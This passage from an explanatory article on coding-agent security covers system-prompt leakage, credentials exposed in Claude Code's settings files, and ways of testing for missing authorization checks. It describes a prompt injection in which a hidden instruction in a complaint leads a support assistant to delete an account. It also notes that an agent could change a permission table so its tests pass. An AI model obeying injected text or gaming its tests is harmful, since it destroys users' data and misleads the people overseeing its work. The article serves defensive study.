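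Only the third step is missing from the Windsurf case. If the sentence appears only in the fourth step, it may be text that the server adds, or the model may have memorized it from an earlier leak. A supposed leak without a version or a date is hard to check.

### Why an installed program cannot keep its prompt secret

If Codeium had encrypted the cancer story, Willison's search would have found nothing. But Windsurf would have needed to decrypt the text before using it, so the key would also have been on his computer. A program that downloads the prompt each time it starts still has to hold the text in the computer's memory and send it in its request to the model. A maker can design the program to reject certificates like mitmproxy's, but the user can change the program. Piebald already offers a tool that rewrites the prompts inside an installed copy of Claude Code.

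A company that wants to hide its prompt has to keep it on its own server. The program then sends only the user's request and information about the project, and the server adds the instructions before passing everything to the model.

| Where the prompt is | In the program's files | In recorded traffic | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program, as plain text | Readable | Readable | Possible |
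| In the program, encrypted | Readable with the key | Readable | Possible |
| Downloaded when the program starts | Perhaps in a saved copy | Readable | Possible |
| Only on the maker's server | Absent | Absent | Possible |

The table assumes that a program holding the prompt sends it in full with its requests, as Claude Code did when Willison intercepted them. In the last row, the prompt reaches the user's computer only if the model repeats it. The maker can train the model to refuse, or filter its answers for passages from the prompt. Both make extraction harder, as GPT-5's resistance to sharing its prompt suggests, but the model still has to read the instructions to follow them.

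Keeping everything on a server also has a disadvantage for the maker's customers. A developer who can read an agent's instructions can find out why it behaves strangely and sometimes correct it, as OpenAI's goblin command allowed. Willison would have liked the same for GPT-5 and wrote that a hidden prompt would be easier to accept if its exact contents were known. Some companies don't hide their prompts. When the French company Mistral released its coding agent Vibe in December 2025, it published the source code and put the main prompts in separate files that anyone can read.

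## What an exposed system prompt gives away

The hidden text from Windsurf, Claude Code and Codex was mostly embarrassing or dull. If one of those prompts had contained a working database password, anyone who found it could have logged in to the database without involving the model at all. The harm from a leak depends on what the tool's maker or its users have put in the model's context:

| Text in the context | Invented example | What a stranger gains |
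|---|---|---|
| Style and workflow | "Keep answers short. Run the tests before you finish." | Ideas to copy |
| Tool descriptions | "`delete_account` removes a customer's account." | A list of actions to try to trigger |
| Safety rules | "Never discuss other customers." | Wording to work around |
| Internal addresses | `http://10.0.0.5/admin` | A target, if another flaw makes it reachable |
| Credentials | `PGPASSWORD=S3cret` | Direct access to a system |

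Many instructions in real prompts concern style and workflow, and some are of little use to a stranger. For example, Willison found in October 2025 that Claude Code's prompt told the model to look up questions about itself in an online index of the documentation. Similarly, Anthropic's prompt for the chat version of Claude Opus 4.5 said the model didn't need to apologize to people who insulted it.

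An attacker who finds a credential in an exposed system prompt can use it without a second flaw, but one who finds an internal address would need a flaw that makes it reachable, such as the one in the link preview that all five agents built for Tenzai.

### OWASP's guidance on leaked prompts

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of ten risks for applications built on language models, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. A developer who puts a password in the prompt, or leaves authorization to the model, has made a mistake even before the prompt leaks. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules without seeing the prompt, by sending messages and observing which ones the model refuses.

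OWASP gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to refuse any request for information about another user. This rule states in English the condition that was missing from the invoice route's code. The model would need such a rule only if it could access other users' information.

A less convincing example from OWASP is a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP says attackers could use this to get around the limit, but knowing the limit doesn't help if the bank's server enforces it. If the server doesn't, a customer could exceed the limit without reading the prompt.

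OWASP also advises leaving user roles and the permission structure out of prompts. That is reasonable for a customer-facing chatbot, but it would be bad advice for a coding agent, which needs to know who may open an invoice before it can write the authorization check. The permission rules in the agent's prompt specify what the server's code should enforce, and an attacker who reads them gains little once the code enforces them.

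Sometimes a prompt leaks because of a missing authorization check. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can run themselves, sent administrators' system prompts to any logged-in user whose browser requested the list of models. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2741* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium) and cites OWASP's guidance. The score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality, which is accurate if the prompt contains a password but overstated if it only sets a tone of voice.

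### A support assistant that can delete accounts

Suppose a shop adds a support assistant to its website. The system prompt includes the sentence "Only administrators may delete accounts", and the model has a tool for deleting them. In the first version, the tool does whatever the model asks:

```python
def delete_account(account_id):
    account = Account.query.get_or_404(account_id)
    db.session.delete(account)
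    db.session.commit()
```

A rule in the system prompt is the only protection against unauthorized deletions. Bob, a customer, writes that he is the administrator on duty and that account 7, which belongs to Alice, is a duplicate. His claims would satisfy the rule, and the model has no reliable way to check them. If it accepts them, it deletes Alice's account. If it refuses, Bob can reword the message and try again.

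If Bob read the prompt and the tool descriptions, he would learn that the assistant can delete accounts and whom to impersonate, which would save him some guessing. But keeping the prompt secret would not make this version safe, because a customer who had never seen it might well try the same lie.

In the second version, the server checks the caller's role:

```python
def delete_account(account_id):
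    if current_user.role != "admin":
        abort(403)
    account = Account.query.get_or_404(account_id)
    db.session.delete(account)
    db.session.commit()
```

As in the invoice route, `current_user` comes from the login session. Bob may still get the model to call the tool, but the server then rejects the request.

| What Bob does | Tool obeys the model | Server checks the role |
|---|---|---|
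| Claims to be an administrator | May succeed | Fails |
| Reads the prompt, then makes the claim | May succeed, with less guessing | Fails |
| Hides an instruction in a complaint that an administrator opens | May succeed | May succeed |

A developer can easily undo the protection in the second version. If the tool takes the role as an argument, as in `delete_account(account_id, role)`, the model supplies the role, so Bob only has to convince the model again. The check is also useless if the assistant connects to the server with its own administrator account, because every request then comes from an administrator.

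The last row of the table describes a prompt injection. Carol, an administrator, asks the assistant to summarize Bob's complaint, which contains a hidden instruction to delete account 7. The model calls the deletion tool during Carol's session, so the role check passes. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. The agent that reads complaints would then have no deletion tool. The shop could also show Carol the name on the account and delete the account only after she clicks to confirm.

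The sentence about administrators is still useful in the second version's prompt because it lets the assistant explain to customers why it can't delete an account.

### Passwords saved by "don't ask again"

Few developers would deliberately write a password into a system prompt. Claude Code, however, saved passwords in a project file as a side effect of approving a command. It asks before running most shell commands, and one of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then adds an "allow" rule to the file `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The result can look like this invented file, modelled on an example in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*:

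```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=S3cret psql -h db.example.com shop)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule is a pattern that covers any command beginning with `npm test`. The second is an exact copy of one command, including the database password.

The harness reads this file to decide which commands need approval, but the file is not part of the system prompt. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md do go straight into the model's context, and Radware's *The New .env* describes credentials appearing in those files also.

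Between 1 and 3 November 2026, the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for the settings file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the results:

| Apiiro's search | Number |
|---|---|
| Public copies of the settings file | 104,185 |
| Copies with at least one secret | 1,122 |
| Different secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Secrets in the wider search | 2,539 |
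| Repositories with secrets in the wider search | 1,994 |

The wider search also covered older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved conversations with agents, so not all of the 2,539 secrets it found came from the 104,185 files. Only about 1.1 percent of those files contained a secret.

The secrets Apiiro found included 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service-role keys, which bypass Row Level Security. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One file held the owner password for a medical-records application's database.

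Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had. A second security company, GitGuardian, counted the credentials that developers had uploaded in this file since January 2025, including those since removed, and found 31,088. About 17 percent of them (5,343) worked when GitGuardian detected them, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026).

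The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen to 959 by October. GitGuardian doesn't know why. Claude Code's newer "auto mode", which relies less on saved approvals, may account for part of the fall, but nobody has confirmed this.

The file also leaked outside GitHub, so deleting it from GitHub does not remove every copy. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* reports finding it in 428 of about 46,500 npm packages, and 33 of those copies contained credentials. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single Docker image (a packaged program ready to run).

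### Why Git and the scanners missed them

Git, the program that records a project's changes, can ignore certain files. A project's own ignore list, `.gitignore`, travels with the project, while a user's personal list stays on one computer. Claude Code puts its settings file on the personal list. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro on the situations this doesn't cover:

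- Someone copies the project to another computer, where the personal list is different.
- The folder becomes a Git project only after Claude Code has created the file.
- Git is already tracking the file, in which case an ignore rule has no effect.

Coding agents can also save changes to Git themselves. Apiiro traced the file's history in 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them, a commit that changed the file listed Claude as co-author. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file, though the developer may have asked it to commit everything in the folder.

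Secret scanners are supposed to catch such mistakes, but they mostly look for recognizable formats, such as a long random string or the prefix a particular company puts on its keys. In the invented file above, `S3cret` has neither, and only the word `PGPASSWORD` before it shows that it is a password. Of the 1,122 files with secrets, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Only 300 files were flagged by both, so together the scanners caught many more than either did alone, but they still missed 215.

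### Anthropic's reply

Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reproduces a reply that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted on Hacker News. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had never removed secrets from the file, since other tools do that, but that Anthropic was looking into it. Cherny also recommended GitHub's secret scanning, called permission rules "old hat", and said everyone should use auto mode instead. Cherny replied "good catch" when a reader pointed out that auto mode could save a secret in the same way.

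Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code adds the file to the ignore list when creating it. The evidence is against this. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 cases, and every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the approval prompt writes. The gaps in the ignore rule also explain how an automatically created file could end up on GitHub.

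A user reported the problem to Anthropic in August 2025, and a bot closed the report in January after 60 days without activity. According to Apiiro, users filed three more reports and Anthropic answered none of them.

Apiiro advises replacing every credential the file has ever contained before cleaning up, because old versions remain in the project's history and in other people's copies. It then suggests keeping secrets in environment variables, so the agent can run `psql "$DATABASE_URL"` and the saved rule contains only the variable's name. Apiiro also suggests approving patterns instead of exact commands. This keeps passwords out of the file but gives the agent more freedom, since a rule allowing every command that starts with `psql` would also allow one that deletes the orders table.

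GitLab, a hosting service similar to GitHub, can reject any upload that adds a file with this name, even if a developer has forgotten the ignore rule. GitLab warns that this doesn't block changes to copies already in the project.

### What attackers have done with agents' credentials

In April 2026, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* reported that there was no public evidence of attackers automatically exploiting these settings files. By December, there was good evidence that attackers were collecting credentials from agents' files and records. 一色 describes three cases in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*.

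At the end of October, someone added a backdoor to the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor says the attackers first obtained a key the company had issued to a contractor and used it to copy old records of agents' work from shared storage. Credentials left in those records helped them get further into the company's systems.

In the second case, a coding agent at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, put a credential in a public repository. An automated scan detected this, and the company withdrew the change, but someone had already used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts. The thief then searched the prompts for more credentials and tried five, all of which were decoys that a security company had planted.

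Infrawatch, which monitors the internet, reported the third case. An attacker found coding agents whose control pages were open to anyone and connected the agents to a fake model on the attacker's server. Everything the agents read or ran then passed through that server, and the attacker collected 77 credentials. Infrawatch also says programs scanning the whole internet now routinely look for the files where Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents keep credentials.

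None of these attacks required knowing a tool maker's system prompt. They are evidence that credentials in agents' files and conversations cause real harm, which already seemed likely after Lovable's chats were exposed.

### The case for keeping prompts secret

The arguments for hiding a prompt that contains no credentials have less evidence behind them. One is that attackers can adapt to a prompt they have read. OWASP describes someone who extracts a prompt that forbids running code and then writes a prompt injection to get around the ban. The scenario isn't based on a reported incident, but the reasoning is sound. An attacker who has the exact text can build a copy of the assistant and try thousands of messages on it without the maker noticing, whereas the same attempts against the real product might trigger an alarm.

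Keeping a system prompt secret therefore has some value when the prompt is the main defence, as it was for the security guidelines that Roshan and Nagesh tested, but much less when a server enforces the rule, as in the second version of the support assistant.

The other argument is that competitors can copy a leaked prompt. F5's *Module 7*, a training course from a company that sells network security products, compares a leaked prompt to leaked source code. It gives no example of a company that lost business from such a leak, but the comparison has some merit because a prompt can make up most of a feature. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode from written instructions. It also added a command to Codex that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget, and Willison found that the command relied mainly on two prompt files.

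A competitor could copy those two files in minutes, but OpenAI published them itself. Willison also noted in 2025 that OpenAI mostly did not seem to stop people from extracting ChatGPT's prompts. The company apparently thinks it has little to lose, perhaps because a competitor with the prompts still doesn't have the model.

### The case for publishing them

Users have an interest in knowing what instructions their tools follow. Someone who builds an application with a coding agent could check whether the agent's prompt mentions authorization at all, or tells it to favour a quick demonstration. Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave a similar reason for leaving Grok's prompts unprotected, saying that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

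Grok also illustrates the benefit of a public system prompt. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and published the change on GitHub, so outsiders could read exactly what it had changed.

Several makers publish prompts or whole programs, though not always for the product a developer is using:

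| Product | What the maker has published | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat applications | System prompts since Claude 3 | April 2026 |
| Claude Code | No source code, apart from the accidental releases | December 2025 |
| Codex command-line program | Source code and prompt files | April 2026 |
| Mistral Vibe | Source code and prompts | December 2025 |
| Kimi CLI | Source code | December 2025 |
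| Grok | Some system prompts | July 2025 |

A published prompt can differ from the one in use, as Grok's did in July 2025. Willison suggested that xAI automatically add every new prompt to its public collection as part of its release process.

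## Finding a missing authorization check before release

Someone has to examine the finished application, preferably before the public can access it, to find out whether a coding agent wrote an authorization check. Reading the agent's prompt can't show this.

### What a static analyzer can match

CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analyzers, have authorization rules that look for the usual guards of a particular framework, such as a login check above a route. The invoice route has a login check, so it passes. A stricter rule could report every query that finds a record by an identifier from the request, but it would also report every route whose ownership check is elsewhere in the application.

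Duarte and colleagues ran Semgrep and CodeQL on 30 versions of real applications, each with a known access-control flaw. Neither tool found any of the flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings, about 213 per version, but only 66 concerned the right file or route, and none described the flaw.

In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared 69 routes before and after developers fixed an access-control flaw in each. Semgrep flagged 17.1 percent of the vulnerable versions and 16.2 percent of the repaired ones, so its warnings barely depended on whether the flaw was present. CodeQL's only query for insecure direct object references is for C#, which none of these applications used.

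A clean scan can therefore give false reassurance. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had Claude models write Python code, scan it with CodeQL and a second analyzer, and repair the problems. The best version of this process cut the number of findings by 57 percent on average. But the tasks covered nine kinds of weakness, which did not include missing ownership checks. An application could go through this process, end with no findings, and still let any user read every invoice.

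### How ABSENTIA reads an application

Duarte and colleagues published ABSENTIA in October 2026. It uses language models to read an application's source code in a fixed order, without running the application:

1. An agent identifies the framework, the database library and the login system. It also works out how the application decides who may see which records, for example by ownership or by role.
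2. Two more agents write search patterns for this particular application's routes, login checks and database queries. Ordinary software applies the patterns and produces a map of the routes and the code behind each one.
3. A separate agent takes each route, reads its code and writes down what the route must guarantee. It then looks for the code that enforces each guarantee.
4. The same agent tries to describe a request that the server would accept although the guarantee forbids it. If it succeeds, it files a report.
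5. A final stage looks for routes that are dangerous only in combination, such as one that stores files under any name the user chooses and another that serves those files to everybody.

A report on the invoice route might look like this invented one:

```
Route:      GET /api/invoices/<invoice_id>
Guarantee:  only the account that owns an invoice can read it
Code:       invoices.py, lines 4-6, no ownership condition
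Request:    GET /api/invoices/41, logged in as Bob
Effect:     the reply contains Alice's invoice
```

The request is the most useful line, because a developer can send it and see what happens. The guarantee is less certain, because the agent infers it from the code. If the code treats invoices as shared throughout, the agent may conclude that the owner wants them shared.

### Nineteen of 30 known flaws

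The 30 flaws come from public advisories about 25 open-source applications, which have a median of 220 routes. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. Duarte and colleagues also ran it on the repaired version of each application, where reporting the same flaw again would be a false alarm. For 17 of the 19 flaws it had found, ABSENTIA did not report the flaw again in the repaired version.

For comparison, they gave each whole application to the same language model, MiniMax-2.5, and asked it to look for flaws in its own way. They also assigned one agent to each route without asking it to write down guarantees and try to break them.

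| Method | Flaws found, of 30 | Reports per application | Reports a second model confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent free to explore | 3 | 6 | 73.6 |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 40.5 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 77 | 50.8 |

Giving each route its own agent produced almost all of the increase in flaws found. The free agent could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the job as finished. Its few reports were mostly right, so covering all 220 routes was a bigger problem for it than recognizing flaws.

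Yang and colleagues' experiment supports this. They pointed Claude Code and Codex, both running a DeepSeek model, at one route at a time and asked for access-control flaws. Claude Code flagged 92 percent of the vulnerable versions and 12 percent of the repaired ones, while Codex flagged 97 percent and 23 percent. So three out of 30 is a poor measure of what a coding agent can find. Telling the agent which route to examine is a big hint, but a short script can do that for every route in turn.

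ABSENTIA's 51 percent may be slightly too high, because the second model, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed the reports. When a security researcher on the team checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts, the researcher confirmed 42 percent of ABSENTIA's reports in the sample, while the model had confirmed 50 percent. A developer with 77 reports can expect to reject about half or somewhat more. ABSENTIA's confidence ratings don't help the developer decide which reports to check first, because most get the highest rating.

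Of the 11 flaws it missed, three were in routes missing from the map, which no agent read. In the other eight cases, an agent read the vulnerable route but didn't report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws on mapped routes, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, but it couldn't find the three missing routes either.

Results also vary between runs. Duarte and colleagues repeated the test five times on the eight smallest applications. ABSENTIA found six of the eight flaws at least once, but only four of them every time.

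A run of ABSENTIA costs between $2 and $316, with a median of $44, or about 20 cents per route. After a code change, ABSENTIA can reuse its verdicts on routes the change doesn't affect, which saved a median of 37 percent of the work. Reusing verdicts saved nothing in eight of the 30 applications, because the change was in a file that most routes depend on.

These are mostly established open-source projects, so the results may not apply to vibe-coded applications. ABSENTIA also reads server code, so it may find few routes to map in a Lovable application where the browser queries Supabase directly.

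### A check that restricts nothing

A reviewer, human or model, can also mistake a useless check for a real one. Yang and colleagues found an example in a business-intelligence platform. The route deletes a personal access token, a key that lets a user's scripts log in to the platform. In Python, its logic would be roughly this:

```python
@app.delete("/api/tokens/<token_id>")
@login_required
def delete_token(token_id):
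    record = {"owner": current_user.id, "token": token_id}
    if not may_delete(current_user, record):
        abort(403)
    Token.query.filter(Token.id == token_id).delete()
    db.session.commit()
    return "", 204
```

The server builds `record` from the identity of whoever sends the request and never looks up the token's real owner, so `may_delete` can approve the wrong person even though the function itself looks correct. If Bob asks to delete Alice's token, the record names Bob as the owner, the check passes, and Alice's scripts stop working.

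Yang and colleagues gave this code to a language model and asked for authorization flaws, but it found none. When they asked whether the route restricted deletion, its answer cited the check. Claude Code and Codex, using the same model, found the flaw when they could read the whole project.

Yang and colleagues built a tool, FLINT, to address this problem. Its language model can flag any access to a record as suspicious, but it can't dismiss a flag. Ordinary program analysis does that by tracing whether the values in a check come from the stored record, the user's request or the user's own identity.

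FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications. Yang and colleagues confirmed each one by attacking their own copy of the application from two low-privilege accounts. In 40 cases the application had no authorization check on the record, and in 41 it checked the wrong record.

FLINT also raises many false alarms. In five complete applications, it flagged about half of the 786 functions that handle requests. Yang and colleagues read the 24 reports in its highest-confidence group and judged eight real or plausible, seven minor and nine wrong.

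### Does AI rarely get access control wrong?

Broken access control made up 28.6 percent of the flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed in vibe-coded applications. *AI Code in the Wild*, by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, puts access control at only 9.6 percent of the flaws that AI introduced. If the lower figure is right, a release check should perhaps concentrate on other kinds of flaws.

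The flaws came from more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in the CVE list, so somebody had already found and reported them. A static analyzer would have overlooked missing checks, but the researchers used theirs, CodeQL, only to describe the code samples on which they tested their AI detector.

The study's method for detecting AI-written code is also weak. Its classifier was right 71.8 percent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, and the published figures imply that it misclassified about 29 percent of the human files as AI. In the CVE data, it attributed less than 25 percent of the flaws to AI. At the same error rate, it would have attributed about 29 percent to AI even if people had written all the code. The human test files date from 2008 to 2010, so the error rate on recent code could be different, but many of the flaws attributed to AI are probably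 in code that people wrote.

Such errors make the AI figure unreliable, but they don't explain why it is low, because they would mainly move it closer to the figure for human code. It is more likely low because of which flaws were counted. The 9.6 percent seems to cover only the kinds of weakness with the highest share of AI-labelled code, led by incorrectly escaped output and weak cryptography. A kind of flaw that people and AI introduce equally often could be very common and still be left out.

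The CVE list also mostly covers widely installed software, so a flaw in one restaurant's ordering site would rarely get an entry. That can't be the whole explanation, because missing authorization is common in the CVE list too. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that it rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses, which is based on CVE entries. The 9.6 percent is therefore weak evidence against the much higher share in Deng's audit, which examined deployed applications directly.

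### Two of 14 developers noticed a problem

Professional programmers who review AI-written code can miss these flaws as well. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The tasks involved security problems that the instructions didn't mention, and only two participants noticed any.

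One of them was building a route that lets users update their profiles. The agent's code worked roughly like this:

```python
@app.post("/update-profile")
def update_profile():
    user = User.query.get_or_404(request.json["user_id"])
    user.bio = request.json["bio"]
    db.session.commit()
    return jsonify(ok=True)
```

The server takes the user's identity from the request, so Bob can send Alice's `user_id` and rewrite her profile. One of the six people who worked on this task saw the problem immediately, and nobody else raised it. The task description specified a request containing a `user_id`, so the agent had followed the instructions literally.

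The other participant repaired a file-upload function and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent brought up denial-of-service attacks, which the participant hadn't considered. As in the study by Sun and colleagues, the participant asked after the agent had finished its work, but one session is very little evidence that this timing helps.

At least 12 of the 14 participants left security out of their first prompt (the paper gives both 12 and 14), even though they had just discussed it in an interview. Experience did not predict who would notice a problem, and the participant who caught the profile flaw had only about two years of experience. The study is too small to show how often developers miss such flaws, but it suggests that a release check should not depend on someone happening to think of the problem.

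### A permission table for four users

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends recording an application's permissions in a file and testing the server against that file at every release. Its sample test uses a logged-out visitor, one ordinary user and an administrator, and compares only the replies' status codes. The test would miss the invoice flaw because it includes only one ordinary user.

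Suppose a small billing application has two customers, Alice and Bob, and an administrator, Carol. Alice owns invoice 41 and Bob owns invoice 42. A fourth user is a visitor who hasn't logged in.

**List the routes and tables.** In a Flask application, the command `flask routes` prints every route. In Postgres, this query lists the tables and whether Row Level Security is on:

```sql
SELECT tablename, rowsecurity FROM pg_tables
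WHERE schemaname = 'public';
```

The list catches forgotten routes, such as the 11 older ones in FrameOps that worked without a key. It leaves out uploaded files, messages inside a WebSocket connection, and functions that run on another service, so someone has to add those by hand.

**Write the permission table.** It should come from the purpose of the application:

| Request | Alice | Bob | Carol | Visitor |
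|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the home page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List invoices | Her own | His own | All | No |
| Read invoice 41 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Delete invoice 41 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open the list of users | No | No | Yes | No |

Filling in the cells brings up rules that nobody has stated, such as whether customers may delete their own invoices. A coding agent can draft the table, but the owner has to approve it because no later step can catch a wrong answer. If the agent derives the table from the existing code, the table will repeat the code's mistakes and every test will pass.

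The test below sends each request as each user and covers every row except the list of invoices. `fresh_app`, `log_in` and `snapshot` are short helpers that depend on the application.

```python
USERS = ["alice", "bob", "carol", "visitor"]

TABLE = {                            # one letter per user
    ("GET", "/"):                    "yyyy",
    ("GET", "/api/invoices/41"):     "ynyn",
    ("DELETE", "/api/invoices/41"):  "nnyn",
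    ("GET", "/admin"):               "nnyn",
}

def test_permissions():
    errors = []
    for (method, address), row in TABLE.items():
        for user, allowed in zip(USERS, row):
            client = fresh_app()     # restores the test data
            if user != "visitor":
                log_in(client, user)
            before = snapshot()      # copies the records
            reply = client.open(address, method=method)
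            if allowed == "y":
                ok = reply.status_code in (200, 204)
            else:
                ok = (reply.status_code in (401, 403, 404)
                      and snapshot() == before)
            if not ok:
                errors.append((user, method, address))
    assert errors == []
```

The test sends 16 requests. If the only mistake is a missing ownership condition on the invoice route, it reports one error, `("bob", "GET", "/api/invoices/41")`.

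The test data has to be restored each time because Carol is allowed to delete invoice 41. Otherwise, the visitor's attempt after hers would get "not found" even if the server would have let the visitor delete it. Alice's successful request is also needed to prove that the invoice exists and that Bob's "not found" is a real refusal. Comparing the records before and after catches a server that deletes the invoice and then returns an error.

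**Compare the contents.** Alice and Bob should both get a normal reply when they list invoices, so the status code can't reveal whether Bob's list includes hers:

```python
def test_bob_lists_only_his_own():
    client = fresh_app()
    log_in(client, "bob")
    reply = client.get("/api/invoices")
    assert {invoice["id"] for invoice in reply.json} == {42}
```

The four users expose different mistakes. Bob exposes the invoice flaw and the useless check on access tokens. The visitor would have exposed the flaw in Claude Code's shop, but finding the one in Codex's shop would have required a fifth user, a seller. The table needs a column for each role in the application, and two users in any role whose members keep private records.

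The requests have to include other people's identifiers wherever the server accepts them. To test the profile route, Bob has to log in and send Alice's `user_id` in the request body. Individual fields are easy to overlook. Testing a row called "create an order" would not show that Bob can create an order already marked "paid", so that case needs its own row. If the browser accesses the database directly, the same users should also query each table without the page's filters and try to write to it.

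**Authorization tests need repeating after every change.** According to OWASP, most authorization problems arise when developers add or change features without working out the effect on permissions. Lovable's public projects became readable again in this way. Security repairs also need retesting, because 15 to 22 percent of them in Surikov's experiment introduced a kind of finding that had not been there before.

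A new route has no row in the table, so another test should compare the table with the output of `flask routes` and fail if any route is missing. The agent must not be able to change the table, because an agent that keeps working until the tests pass could turn an "n" into a "y" instead of repairing the route. The release test should use an owner-approved copy of the table, stored outside the project.

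Testing an application with 220 routes as four users takes at least 880 requests. A computer can send those in minutes, but a person needs much longer to fill in 880 cells. Developers of a large application might therefore use a tool like ABSENTIA to decide which routes to look at first.

### What an app builder could enforce

A restaurant owner will not write this test, but an app builder could run most of it. It generates the routes and tables, so it can list them, create the four accounts and send the requests. It could also make the application refuse any request for which nobody has written a rule:

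```python
RULES = {
    "home": lambda user, args: True,
    "login": lambda user, args: True,
    "get_invoice": lambda user, args:
        is_admin(user) or owns_invoice(user, args["invoice_id"]),
}

@app.before_request
def check_rule():
    rule = RULES.get(request.endpoint)
    if rule is None or not rule(current_user, request.view_args):
        abort(403)
```

If an agent adds a route and forgets its rule, the route rejects every request, including Carol's, so the mistake is as noticeable as a table left closed under Supabase's new default. Yang and colleagues found 112 flaws, 40 of which had no check on the record. Rejecting requests by default would have forced someone to write a check in those 40 cases, but it would have done little about most of the others, which had the wrong kind of check. An agent can still write `True` as the rule for invoices, like `USING (true)`, but the permission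 test catches this because Bob then receives Alice's invoice.

An app builder could draft many of these rules itself. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that sits outside an application and infers who owns each record from the database structure. For example, an `account_id` column links each invoice to an account. The guard blocked every attack in the paper's tests and raised few false alarms. An ordinary policy engine, which applies fixed rules without a language model, made the same decisions about incoming requests when it had the same information. An app builder that designed the database already has that information, so it could write an ownership rule for every table with a column like `account_id` and ask the app's owner about exceptions.

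Finally, an app builder could refuse to publish an app while the test reports an error. Some errors will be false alarms, such as when the draft table wrongly marks a restaurant menu as private, so the owner needs a way to correct the table. An owner in a hurry may approve everything, as people do with prompts about trusting a folder. The app builder could make that harder by asking about each failed request separately, for example whether Bob should be able to open Alice's invoice.
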